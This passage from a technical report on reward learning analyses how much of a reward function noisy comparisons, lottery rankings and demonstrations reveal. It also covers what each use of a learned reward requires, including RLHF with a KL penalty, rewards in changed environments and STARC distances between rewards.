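so mistakes are common when the returns are close and rare when they are far apart. Solving for the difference gives

G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = α log(p/(1−p))

An observer who knows α and sees the same comparison many times can estimate p, and from it how much better one trajectory is than the other. At α = 1, a person whose reward is (3, 2, 0) prefers the first outcome to the second 73% of the time and the second to the third 88% of the time. For a person whose reward is (3, 1, 0), the two percentages are swapped. If neither person made mistakes, they would always give the same answers.

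Noisy choices therefore give more information than a ranking alone. The observer can still recover the ranking, because a person picks the better trajectory more than half of the time.

An observer who compares every trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory learns all returns up to a constant, because the comparisons don't reveal the return of the reference itself. Skalse and colleagues use the result on returns that differ by a constant to conclude that noisy comparisons of trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. If all states are reachable, these changes are special cases of shaping and redistribution, so the observer can also compute the entropy-regularized policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that choices between state sequences determine the return up to a constant, and hence the optimal policy, if the person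 choosing sees every state in the sequences.

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine even the constant, because one of the fragments can be empty. If a person with α = 1 prefers a transition to the empty fragment 88% of the time, that transition's reward is about 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward except on impossible transitions, but they note that this depends on a very flexible choice of comparisons. They leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

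If all the fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to every return, so it doesn't change how any two fragments compare. But in an environment with terminal states, the constant can change the optimal policy, as we saw in the discussion of shaping.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

These results assume that the observer knows the temperature and the form of the noise, and has unlimited data. An unknown temperature matters little because it only adds positive scaling to the permitted changes, as it did for softmax policies.

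The form of the noise matters more. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences in return. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, however far apart the returns are. The frequencies then contain no more information than a ranking. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann model at α = 1 would infer a difference of 2.2 for every pair of outcomes with different returns. With three such outcomes, the observer could detect the error. The difference between the best and the worst should be the sum of the other two differences, or 4.4, and the model would then predict a mistake only about 1% of the time.

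Subtler errors in the model of human choice are harder to notice. Suppose a person judges the difference between two returns with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A return of 1 then beats 0 in 84% of comparisons, and a return of 2 beats 0 in 98%. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with α = 1 will infer returns of 1.67 and 3.76 from these frequencies. Under the true returns, an even chance of 2 or 0 is worth the same as a sure 1, but the observer will conclude that the gamble is better.

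Checking that differences add up does not catch every error. Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann model but judges outcomes by the square root of their return. Returns of 10, 4 and 0 then look like 3.16, 2 and 0, and these numbers fit all of the person's choices perfectly. The observer will value a coin toss between 10 and 0 at 1.58 and choose a sure payment of 4, valued at 2, although the coin toss is worth 5 on average.

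A person may also judge fragments by something other than their return. One alternative is regret, the amount by which a fragment falls short of optimal behaviour:

V*(s₀) − G(ζ) − γⁿV*(sₙ)

where ζ leads from s₀ to sₙ in n steps. Shaping leaves regret unchanged, because the potentials in G cancel those in V*. Conversely, if two rewards give every single transition the same regret, we can solve the formula for R and find that they differ by shaping with Φ = V₁* − V₂*, apart from impossible transitions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits Knox and colleagues with showing that the regret model has better identifiability properties than the model based on a fragment's return. Regret includes the value of the state in which a fragment ends, so it can capture the cost of ending an episode too early or too late.

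Unlimited data is also a strong assumption when the person rarely makes mistakes. In the coin-toss example at α = 0.5, a person choosing between a sure 4 and 0 picks the 0 about once in 3,000 comparisons. If the sure payment is 6, this falls to about once in 160,000. An observer who sees a hundred comparisons of each pair will probably see no mistakes in either case, and so learn only how the person ranks the options.

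The observer doesn't need to compare every pair of trajectories. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that graded comparisons determine the returns of the compared trajectories, up to a constant, if a chain of comparisons connects them. This does not extend to trajectories outside the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a few well-chosen comparisons can in principle determine the weights, since each comparison gives a linear equation for them. The paper warns that in practice nobody knows whether the reward has this form or which comparisons to choose, so data sets should be much larger.

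A finite environment always has such features, one for each transition, so exact choice probabilities for finitely many pairs are enough. The number of pairs grows with the number of transitions.

### Lotteries over trajectories

A ranking can also reveal how far apart outcomes are in value if the person compares lotteries. If someone prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to the sure payment, the payment's value to them is less than halfway between the values of 0 and 10, which is the information the coin-toss problem requires.

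Skalse and colleagues prove that a ranking of all lotteries over trajectories determines the reward up to k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions. Their proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which two utility functions rank all lotteries the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Applied to returns, this gives G₂ = cG₁ + b with c > 0, by the same reasoning as for stochastic policies but with lotteries in place of random mixes. Scaling the reward accounts for c, and the result on returns that differ by a constant accounts for b.

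For fragments, b must be zero because the empty fragment has a return of 0, so only scaling and a mask of impossible transitions remain. If lotteries may include sequences that can't occur in the environment, no transitions can be masked. Skalse and Abate show that, over all sequences from a given start state, multiplying the return by a positive factor and adding a constant corresponds exactly to scaling and shaping the reward.

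Two reward functions that rank lotteries over trajectories the same way also rank policies the same way, because every policy produces such a lottery and J is its expected return. The converse is false. Adding 5 in one of the two start states preserves the ranking of policies but not that of lotteries, since a lottery, unlike a policy, can put all its weight on one start state. The same ranking of lotteries doesn't guarantee the same entropy-regularized policy at a known temperature, because scaling a reward function by a positive constant changes that policy but not the ranking.

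All of this assumes that people rank lotteries by expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, which averages 5.5. Economists model such risk aversion by applying a concave function to the return. The transformed return is usually not the return of any reward function, because whether the agent should take a gamble may depend on the return it has already received, and a Markov reward cannot depend on the past. Someone who fits a reward function to a risk-averse person's choices may therefore find that none fits exactly.

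### What a bare ranking leaves open

The ranking of fragments is the easier case. It compares single transitions with each other and with the empty fragment, so any change that preserves the ranking must preserve the order of the rewards and their signs. Skalse and colleagues call such a change a zero-preserving monotonic transformation. It applies one strictly increasing function f, with f(0) = 0, to every reward. Changing the rewards (3, 2, 0) to (3, 1, 0) is an example. Changing them to (4, 3, 1) is not, because 0 becomes 1, although the ranking of whole trajectories stays the same.

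Positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions always preserve the ranking of fragments, and no change preserves it unless it combines a monotonic transformation with such a mask. Within these bounds, the answer depends on the environment:

- Suppose that there is one state and two actions that pay 1 and 1.5, with γ = 0.5. Taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which ties with taking the second action once. Any other reward must preserve this tie, so only scaling is allowed.
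- Suppose that the agent can only move from one state to another, for a positive reward, and then stay there for nothing. Every non-empty fragment that begins in the first state has the same return, and all other fragments have a return of 0. Any positive reward for the move gives the same ranking.

For whole trajectories, the 2023 paper by Skalse and colleagues gives only a lower bound. K-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions always preserve the ranking, but in some environments other changes do too. The permitted changes for each kind of data are:

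| Data | Whole trajectories | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns | zero-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | mask of impossible transitions |
| Boltzmann choices, known temperature | k-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | mask of impossible transitions |
| Ranking of lotteries | k-initial shaping, positive scaling, mask of unreachable transitions | positive scaling, mask of impossible transitions |
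| Bare ranking | the same as for lotteries, and in some environments more | positive scaling and mask of impossible transitions; in some environments, other zero-preserving monotonic transformations |

Skalse and colleagues also argue that the ranking of fragments determines the ranking of whole trajectories, because a trajectory's return is the limit of the returns of its opening fragments. This can fail for ties, although no other reward with the same fragment ranking can reverse a strict preference. Let γ = 0.5. One action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the reward is −1 at every step forever. Another gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The first trajectory has a return of 1 − ½ − ¼ − … = 0, so the two tie. If the reward of 1 becomes 1.1, the first trajectory is better by 0.1. But its opening fragments have returns of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on with the original reward,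 and 1.1, 0.6, 0.35 and so on with the new one. Both sequences are positive and decreasing, so the ranking of fragments is the same. The problem can't arise if all episodes end within a fixed number of steps.

Later work has found the exact class of rewards that rank every sequence of state-action pairs alike, including impossible sequences. Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that if γ ≥ 0.5 and two rewards R(s,a) give the same ranking, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Unlike a ranking of unrelated outcomes, this ranking determines the relative distances between returns, because a sequence can mix rewards over time just as a lottery mixes them by chance.

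Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 repeatedly chooses among rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Choosing 2 forever has a return of 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. Alternating between 3 and 0 has a return of 3 + ¾ + 3/16 + … = 4, so the two tie. If the middle reward were 1 instead of 2, choosing it forever would have a return of only 2, and the tie would break. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) rank trajectories the same way for a single decision, but they therefore rank them differently when the decision repeats.

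In general, suppose a reward lies a fraction x of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. Repeating it forever gives the same return as a sequence of highest and lowest rewards in which the highest has a share x of the total discounted weight, 1/(1−γ). Such a sequence exists if x/(1−γ) is a sum of distinct terms from 1, γ, γ², …. This is possible for every x when γ ≥ 0.5, and at γ = 0.5 it is the same as writing 2x in binary. Any reward function that ranks trajectories the same way must preserve this tie, and therefore x.

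The theorem also shows that we can detect when a person judges by the square root of the return. If γ ≥ 0.5 and that person compares enough long sequences, no reward function will fit all their choices, except in special cases such as when all rewards are equal.

### Derivation: how small the discount can be

Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether their theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5. The theorem holds for γ ≥ 1/3 and can fail for smaller γ.

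For example, let γ = 0.25 and let the rewards be 3, y and 0, with y strictly between 1 and 2. When two sequences first differ, their rewards at that step differ by more than 1. All later steps together can offset at most 3(¼ + 1/16 + …) = 1 of that difference, discounted to the same step. The first difference therefore determines which sequence ranks higher, as in alphabetical order, so every y between 1 and 2 gives the same ranking of sequences. The ranking of policies still depends on y.

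For γ ≥ 1/3, both sequences in the tie can mix the highest and lowest rewards. Rescale the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and suppose that the middle reward x is at most ½. Compare a sequence that begins with x and one that begins with 0, where every later reward is 0 or 1. At each later step the difference between them is −1, 0 or 1, so they tie if

x = d₁γ + d₂γ² + d₃γ³ + …

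for some choice of dₜ from −1, 0 and 1. If γ ≥ 1/3, such sums cover every number from −γ/(1−γ) to γ/(1−γ), and this range includes ½. If x is more than ½, we compare a sequence that begins with 1 and one that begins with x, and apply the same argument to 1 − x. Every middle reward therefore takes part in a tie that fixes its position.

### Environments where some sequences are impossible

In an environment with a single state, every sequence of actions is possible, so the theorem gives the exact class of reward changes that preserve the ranking of trajectories. These are positive scaling and adding a constant, and adding a constant is k-initial shaping in this case. The lower bound in the 2023 paper is therefore exact in some environments.

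Trees are the other extreme, because each final state can be reached by only one path. Skalse and Abate observe that any transformation of the return is then possible, since we can adjust the last reward on each path without affecting the others. Any increasing transformation preserves the ranking, which is why so many rewards give the same ranking in the one-decision example. Skalse and Abate argue that such constructions matter little in practice, since they require detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward would not lead to the same behaviour in a different one. They leave restricted sets of trajectories to future work, and no exact description for arbitrary environments seems to have appeared since.

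Even without a general formula, we can describe the class for a particular environment with finitely many trajectories. Each comparison of two trajectories is a linear equation or inequality in the rewards, and the class is the set of rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding two rewards in the class, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another reward in the class. For example, adding (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) gives (6, 3, 0), which ranks the three trajectories in the same order as both.

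## Which uses of a reward need which kind of agreement

A learned reward is safe for a given use if every reward that fits the data would give the same result. Any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must therefore be equivalent for that use. Earlier sections covered which rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish, and this section covers which kind of agreement each use requires.

### What each use requires

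Exact optimization requires the least agreement. If an algorithm always finds an optimal policy, the learned reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

Many algorithms search only a limited set of policies, for example because a neural network is too small to represent the best policy or a robot has to act without seeing the whole state. As we saw, two rewards with the same optimal policies can disagree about which policy in the set is best. Any two policies could make up the set, so a reward that has to work for every limited set must rank all policies in the right order, which is policy-order equivalence. Using a reward to choose between finished agents also requires this, because the agents could have any two policies.

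A policy ranking doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. In the one-decision example, switching from the second action to the first raises J by 1 under (3, 2, 0) and by 2 under (6, 4, 0). If switching carries a fixed penalty of 1.5, it is worthwhile only under the doubled reward. To preserve every difference in policy value, a replacement reward must satisfy J₂ = J₁ + b for some constant b. This holds exactly when R₂ − R₁ is trivial, in which case the two rewards have the same A* and are soft-policy equivalent.

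Training at a fixed temperature also requires soft-policy equivalence, by definition, as does predicting how a softmax agent at a known temperature will act. An observer who learned the reward with the wrong temperature can still predict the agent's behaviour by reusing that temperature. The error matters when someone uses the learned reward with a different temperature.

No equivalence in this report is fine enough to determine what an expert wants. In the two-state example, the same behaviour fits both an expert who likes being in s₂ and one who likes travelling there. Skalse and Abate point out that this ambiguity doesn't matter for imitation, where the learned reward only has to help an agent copy the expert, but that inferring the expert's true intentions is crucial when the aim is to understand the expert.

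### Derivation: adding rewards together

Designers often add rewards for different things, such as finishing a task and saving energy. Suppose one of these rewards is a learned reward R', replacing the true reward R, and C is the sum of the others. If R' and R have the same A*, then J' = J + b. Adding C to both rewards changes J and J' by the same amount for each policy, so R + C and R' + C rank all policies the same way, whatever C is.

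A designer who wants only an optimal policy for the sum needs the same agreement. Suppose that R + C and R' + C have the same optimal policies for every C. If C = −R, the first sum is the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Every policy is then also optimal under R' − R, so R' − R is trivial and R and R' have the same A*.

For example, let the true reward for three actions be (3, 2, 0) and the learned reward be (6, 4, 0). These rank all policies alike. If the designer then adds a penalty of 1.5 for the first action, the true reward becomes (1.5, 2, 0), which makes the second action best, while the learned reward becomes (4.5, 4, 0), which makes the first action best.

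### Matching data to uses

The table below applies the rule to the kinds of data from earlier sections. It assumes unlimited data, a correct model of how the data arise, and an unchanged environment in which the agent can reach every state. "No" means the data aren't enough in general, though they may be in special cases.

| Data | Finding an optimal policy | Ranking all policies | Fixed temperature or sums of rewards |
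|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert who takes every optimal action | yes | no | no |
| Softmax expert, known temperature | yes | yes | yes |
| Softmax expert, unknown temperature | yes | yes | no |
| Error-free ranking of trajectories | only if actions have certain results | no | no |
| Boltzmann choices between trajectories, known temperature | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranking of lotteries over trajectories | yes | yes | no |

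Skalse and colleagues conclude that the reward ambiguity left by most kinds of data does no harm if the goal is to compute an optimal policy and use it. The exception is error-free comparisons when actions have random results.

Two kinds of data can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose the coin toss pays 10 or 0 and the sure payment is y. If an optimal expert always chooses the coin toss, y must be below 5 but could be negative. A ranking of the three outcomes shows that y is between 0 and 10, but it could be above 5. Together, they show that y is between 0 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always helps if neither is finer than the other. They add that most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so observing several environments may help more than combining kinds of data.

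### Language models trained on comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of answers. We can treat this as a one-decision environment in which the prompt x is the start state, the whole answer y is the action, and the episode then ends. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score r(x,y). They use the Boltzmann model of noisy choice at α = 1, known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

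In the previous section, people could compare trajectories from different start states, which left only one constant unknown. Here people compare only answers to the same prompt, so one constant per prompt remains unknown. Changing these constants is potential shaping, with Φ(x) equal to minus the constant for prompt x. The comparisons therefore determine A*, and if people choose as the model assumes, the learned scores are good enough to rank policies and to train at a fixed temperature.

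Some uses need only weaker agreement. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The result depends only on the order of the scores within each prompt, so even error-free comparisons, which reveal only that order, would be enough.

Training the language model itself requires more. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard method, which rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from its original policy π_ref. For each prompt, the trained policy π maximizes

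Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence turns this into

Σ π(y|x) (r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)) + β H(π(·|x))

which is the entropy-regularized objective at temperature β, with β log π_ref added to the reward. The best policy is the softmax of this sum, so it gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

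A constant for the prompt cancels out, but a change of scale does not. Suppose that there are three possible answers, with original probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and that β = 1. The probabilities after each procedure are:

| Scores | Best of 4 | Training with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | (0.590, 0.347, 0.063) | (0.597, 0.329, 0.074) |
| (8, 7, 5) | (0.590, 0.347, 0.063) | (0.597, 0.329, 0.074) |
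| (3, 1, 0) | (0.590, 0.347, 0.063) | (0.753, 0.153, 0.094) |
| (6, 4, 0) | (0.590, 0.347, 0.063) | (0.827, 0.168, 0.005) |

The scale of the scores depends on how consistent people's choices are. The Bradley–Terry model assumes α = 1, so if the people who compare answers have α = 2, the learned scores are half the true rewards. Training with the same β then has the same effect as doubling the penalty on the true reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* notes that developers normalize the scores for stability. Subtracting the average score does no harm, but dividing all scores by their standard deviation σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. A β that works well for one reward model may therefore be too high or too low for another.

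*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability if the reward has enough weight relative to the penalty. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer one answer, 40% prefer another, and the original model gives both the same probability. The gap between the scores is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Training with β = 1 gives the answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, but training with β = 0.1 gives them 98% and 2%.

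Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are not enough for uses that compare answers to different prompts. Suppose a developer has scored three answers to one prompt as 3, 2 and 0 and two answers to another as 1 and 0, and wants to keep the two highest-scoring answers of the five. Those are the answers to the first prompt that scored 3 and 2. Adding 5 to both scores for the second prompt fits the comparisons equally well, but then the top two are the answers to that prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), which studies this kind of selection, shows that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can make almost any share of the variation in scores lie between prompts. It also shows that these constants are not arbitrary for a reward model trained to predict numerical ratings, because the training penalizes constants that move a prompt's scores away from its average rating. The resulting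 scores are still only as comparable across prompts as the ratings are.

The same problem affects averages. A developer can use the average score to compare two language models on the same prompts, because the unknown constants cancel. If the models answer different prompts, the difference in average score may come entirely from the constants.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

In the table of data and uses, we assume that the observer knows how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the observer's model of the expert are harmless. Let f(R) be the policy that the observer expects under the reward R, and let g(R) be the policy that the expert actually follows. The observer sees g(R) and infers some reward R' with f(R') = g(R). We say that f tolerates g for a given use if every such R' is equivalent to R for that use. Skalse and Abate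 also require that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that f is informative enough for the use when the expert does follow it.

If f meets this last condition, it tolerates a different model g exactly when the expert always behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. Suppose that g(R) = f(t(R)), where t(R) is equivalent to R. The observer then infers a reward that f cannot distinguish from t(R). This reward is equivalent to t(R) and therefore to R. Conversely, if f tolerates g, any reward R' that the observer infers is equivalent to R and satisfies f(R') = g(R), so we can choose t(R) = R'.

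The same wrong model can therefore be harmless for one use and harmful for another. Suppose the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with temperature α and needs to recover the policy ranking. Of the changes to the reward that preserve the ranking, only scaling affects the Boltzmann-rational policy, and it has the same effect as changing the temperature. A wrong temperature is therefore the only error in the model that still lets the observer recover the ranking. This holds however the true temperature depends on the reward, so the expert may be more careful when more is at stake.

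If the observer needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The observer recovers the advantages from the logarithms of the action probabilities, and so infers that the most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones. Skalse and Abate prove that the model tolerates any expert who takes every action with positive probability and whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

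For example, let the true reward be (3, 2, 0), and suppose the expert takes the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. An observer who assumes α = 1 will infer advantages of 0, −0.92 and −0.51, which correctly rank the first action best but wrongly rank the third above the second. If the expert instead takes the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the observer will again identify the best action, but will infer an advantage of −2.89 for both of the others, although their true rewards are 2 and 0.

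An observer who mistakes one kind of softmax expert for the other can even infer the wrong optimal policy. In the earlier example, all rewards were zero, and one action ended the episode while another led to a second choice. If ending the episode immediately instead gives a reward of 0.2, it becomes the optimal action. But with α = 1 and γ = 0.5, an entropy-regularized expert values the later entropy bonus at about 0.35, so it continues to the second choice 54% of the time. An observer who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that continuing is optimal.

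Skalse and Abate prove that the entropy-regularized model also tolerates only a wrong temperature if the observer needs the policy ranking. If the observer needs only the optimal policies, they find the errors it tolerates hard to describe intuitively, and state no theorem. The model of an optimal expert tolerates no errors, because the expert's behaviour reveals only the optimal policies, so there is no unneeded information for an error to affect.

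A continuous model f of the expert's behaviour must depend on the scale of the reward R, unless the expert behaves the same way under every reward. If f ignores scale, then f(R) = f(cR) for every c > 0. As c goes to zero, f(cR) approaches f(0), so f(R) = f(0) for every R. Skalse and Abate therefore expect many other models to tolerate a wrong temperature too.

They also prove that none of the three models is robust to an error in the transition function, however small, even if the observer needs only the optimal policies. The same is true of an error in the discount if the agent's actions affect where it goes. This is because the permitted changes to a reward depend on the environment. That dependence also causes problems when the observer's model of the environment is correct but the environment later changes.

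### Using a reward in a different environment

Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The rewards (4, 4) and (8, 0) have the same average, so they differ only by successor redistribution, and every policy in this environment has the same expected return under both. If the probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.9, the averages become 4 and 0.8. If another action gives a certain reward of 2, an agent should choose the original action under the first reward but not under the second.

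Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be wrong by any amount after such a change. Let τ₁ be the old transition function, τ₂ the new one, R₁ any reward, and L(s,a) any numbers at all. Some reward R₂ then differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁, but satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S')] = L(s,a)

under τ₂, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

To prove this, consider one state-action pair, with old probabilities p and new probabilities q. The reward must have one given average under p and another under q, which gives two linear equations. Since p and q are different and both sum to 1, neither is a multiple of the other, so the equations always have a solution. In the example, the rewards (−116, 124) keep the average at 4 under the old probabilities and make it 100 under the new ones.

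A smaller change in the probabilities requires larger rewards. If the probabilities change only to 0.49 and 0.51, the rewards have to be (−4,796, 4,804). If we know that all rewards lie between 0 and 8, this change can move the average by at most 0.08. The theorem therefore shows what the data alone do not rule out, and an observer who can also limit the size of the rewards can rule out more.

The two rewards can also lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to move right, it goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward is 1 for all three moves, while another is −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, so both average 1. When moves to the left have the opposite values and straight moves up or down have value 0,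 the two rewards have the same average for every action. If the agent no longer slips, the first reward makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

If the reward can depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting rewards to this form as one way to avoid the problem, provided that the true reward has this form, but they caution that other ambiguity may remain. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of r and leads with probability ½ to a room where the agent receives y, and otherwise ends the episode. With γ = 0.5, the action is worth r + y/4, so (r, y) = (0, 8) and (2, 0) both give 2. If the probability of reaching the room falls to 0.1, the action is worth r + y/20, which is 0.4 for (0, 8) and 2 for (2, 0).

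Changing the discount causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go straight to a final state or take a detour through an intermediate state. Raising the reward for entering the intermediate state by γX and lowering the next reward by X is potential shaping, so we cannot infer X from any policy learned with discount γ. Under a new discount γ', the value of the detour changes by (γ − γ')X. If γ = 0.5, γ' = 0.6 and X = 100, the detour is worth 10 less, which may make it the worse choice.

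The unknown constants for a language model's prompts can also become harmful in a new environment. They do no harm if only the mix of prompts changes, because A* doesn't depend on the start distribution. But if developers use the same scores to train a model on whole conversations, in which an answer affects what the user asks next, the constant for the next prompt becomes part of the return. If the constant is 5 higher for one prompt than for another and γ = 0.9, an answer that leads the user to the first prompt gets a return 4.5 higher than an equally good answer that leads to the second. Comparisons between single answers can't reveal this error.

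A stronger kind of agreement does not depend on the transitions. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all lotteries over trajectories alike from every state exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. These lotteries include ones over sequences that are impossible in the current environment. Every policy in every environment produces such a lottery, so two rewards that agree in this way rank all policies alike under every transition function, as long as the discount stays the same.

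The converse fails, as Skalse and Abate show with a small example. Suppose an action in s₁ gives reward 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and all other rewards are zero. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.5. In any given environment, the action's average reward is either positive under both functions or zero under both. Both functions therefore rank policies by how often they take this action, or rank them all equal. But they rank lotteries differently, because a lottery can put all its weight on either transition, and the functions rank the two transitions in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which reward functions rank policies alike under every transition function.

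### Derivation: the same optimal policies in every environment

If two rewards rank all policies alike under every transition function, they also have the same optimal policies under every transition function. A published conjecture is that the converse also holds, except when the optimal policies don't depend on the transitions. For example, if each state has one action that always gives a reward of 0 and all its other actions give less, the best policy under any transition function is to take the zero-reward action in every state.

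In August 2026, a reader objected, correctly, that two rewards can agree about every action that is ever optimal and disagree about actions that never are. For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and there are two states with four actions each. Two of the actions are good and give a reward of 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The other two are bad and give −10 and −20 under R₁. R₂ is the same as R₁ except that the rewards of the two bad actions are swapped.

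An agent that takes only good actions never receives a negative reward, so V* is at least 0 in every state. No reward is above 1, so V* is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A bad action is therefore worth at most −10 + ½ × 2 = −9, so it is never optimal, whatever the transitions. Removing the bad actions changes neither V* nor the optimal policies, and the remaining rewards are the same under R₁ and R₂. R₁ and R₂ therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment.

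The exception in the conjecture doesn't apply, because these policies depend on the transitions. If one good action in s₁ leads to s₂ and the other stays in s₁, only the first is optimal. If the two actions swap destinations, only the second is optimal.

Whatever the transitions, the policy that always takes the first bad action has value −20 under R₁ and −40 under R₂, while the policy that always takes the second has value −40 under R₁ and −20 under R₂. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders in every environment, so the conjecture is false as stated. The reader suggested excluding policies that can never be optimal, and whether the conjecture then holds seems to be an open question.

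## Rewards that almost agree

A learned reward almost never falls into the same equivalence class as the true one, because data are finite and models are imperfect. If the true reward is (3, 2, 0), neither (3, 2.01, 0) nor (−3, −2, 0) is policy-order equivalent to it. The first makes almost no difference, but the second makes the worst action the best. To tell such cases apart, we need to measure how far two rewards are from agreeing.

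The L2 distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how closely they agree. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note that it can be tiny for rewards with opposite policy orders and huge for rewards with the same order. For example, (0.003, 0.002, 0) and its negative are only 0.007 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. (3, 2, 0) and (300, 200, 0) are 357 apart, but they rank all policies the same way.

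### Regret and two demands on a distance

A distance between rewards is more useful if it tracks how much value is lost by using one in place of the other. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward, and that an agent switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under the learned reward R₂. The regret of the switch is the true value it loses, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Regret depends on the scale of R₁, so we divide it by the range of J₁, the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. Let Reg(R₁, R₂) be the largest normalized regret over all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). It lies between 0, when no such switch loses true value, and 1, when some switch leads from the best policy to the worst.

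This definition covers an agent that optimizes R₂ fully, but also one that stops early or can reach only some policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues place two demands on a distance d:

- It is sound if there is a constant U such that Reg(R₁, R₂) ≤ U·d(R₁, R₂) for all rewards, so a small distance guarantees small regret.
- It is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that Reg(R₁, R₂) ≥ L·d(R₁, R₂) whenever R₁ is non-trivial, so small regret guarantees a small distance. Two trivial rewards must also have distance zero.

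The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Soundness and completeness are each easy to satisfy alone. A distance of 1 between any two different rewards is sound, and a distance of 0 between all rewards is complete, but neither distance is informative.

### Building a STARC distance

STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". It is a family of distances that all use the same three steps.

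The first step removes shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward with one representative of its class. We can use the advantage function of any fixed policy π:

A^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')] − V^π(s)

As with A*, two rewards have the same A^π exactly when shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. The proofs use A^π instead of A* because they need a linear map, and the maximum in V* makes A* nonlinear. For example, the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0) are negatives of each other, but their optimal advantages, (0, −1, −3) and (−3, −2, 0), are not.

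The second step removes scale by dividing the representative by its size, for example its L2 norm. Trivial rewards have a representative of zero, which we leave unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the two results, here half the L2 distance so that the maximum is 1.

For (3, 2, 0), the uniformly random policy has value 5/3, so the advantages are (4/3, 1/3, −5/3). Dividing by their norm gives (0.62, 0.15, −0.77). The same steps turn (3, 1, 0) into (0.77, −0.15, −0.62). Half the L2 distance between the two normalized vectors is about 0.19.

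The table compares the true reward (3, 2, 0) with several learned rewards. The last two columns give the loss, as a share of the range, for the worst possible switch and for full optimization.

| Learned reward | L2 distance | STARC distance | Worst switch | Full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0) | 3.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0 |
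| (3, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (−3, −2, 0) | 7.21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fully optimizing (3, 1, 0) loses no value under (3, 2, 0), because the first action is best under both rewards. Partial optimization can still lose value. Suppose the optimizer moves from always taking the second action to taking the first action a third of the time and the third action otherwise. Both policies are worth 1 under (3, 1, 0), but under (3, 2, 0) the value drops from 2 to 1, which is a third of the range.

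The first two steps remove exactly the differences that don't affect the policy order, so the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

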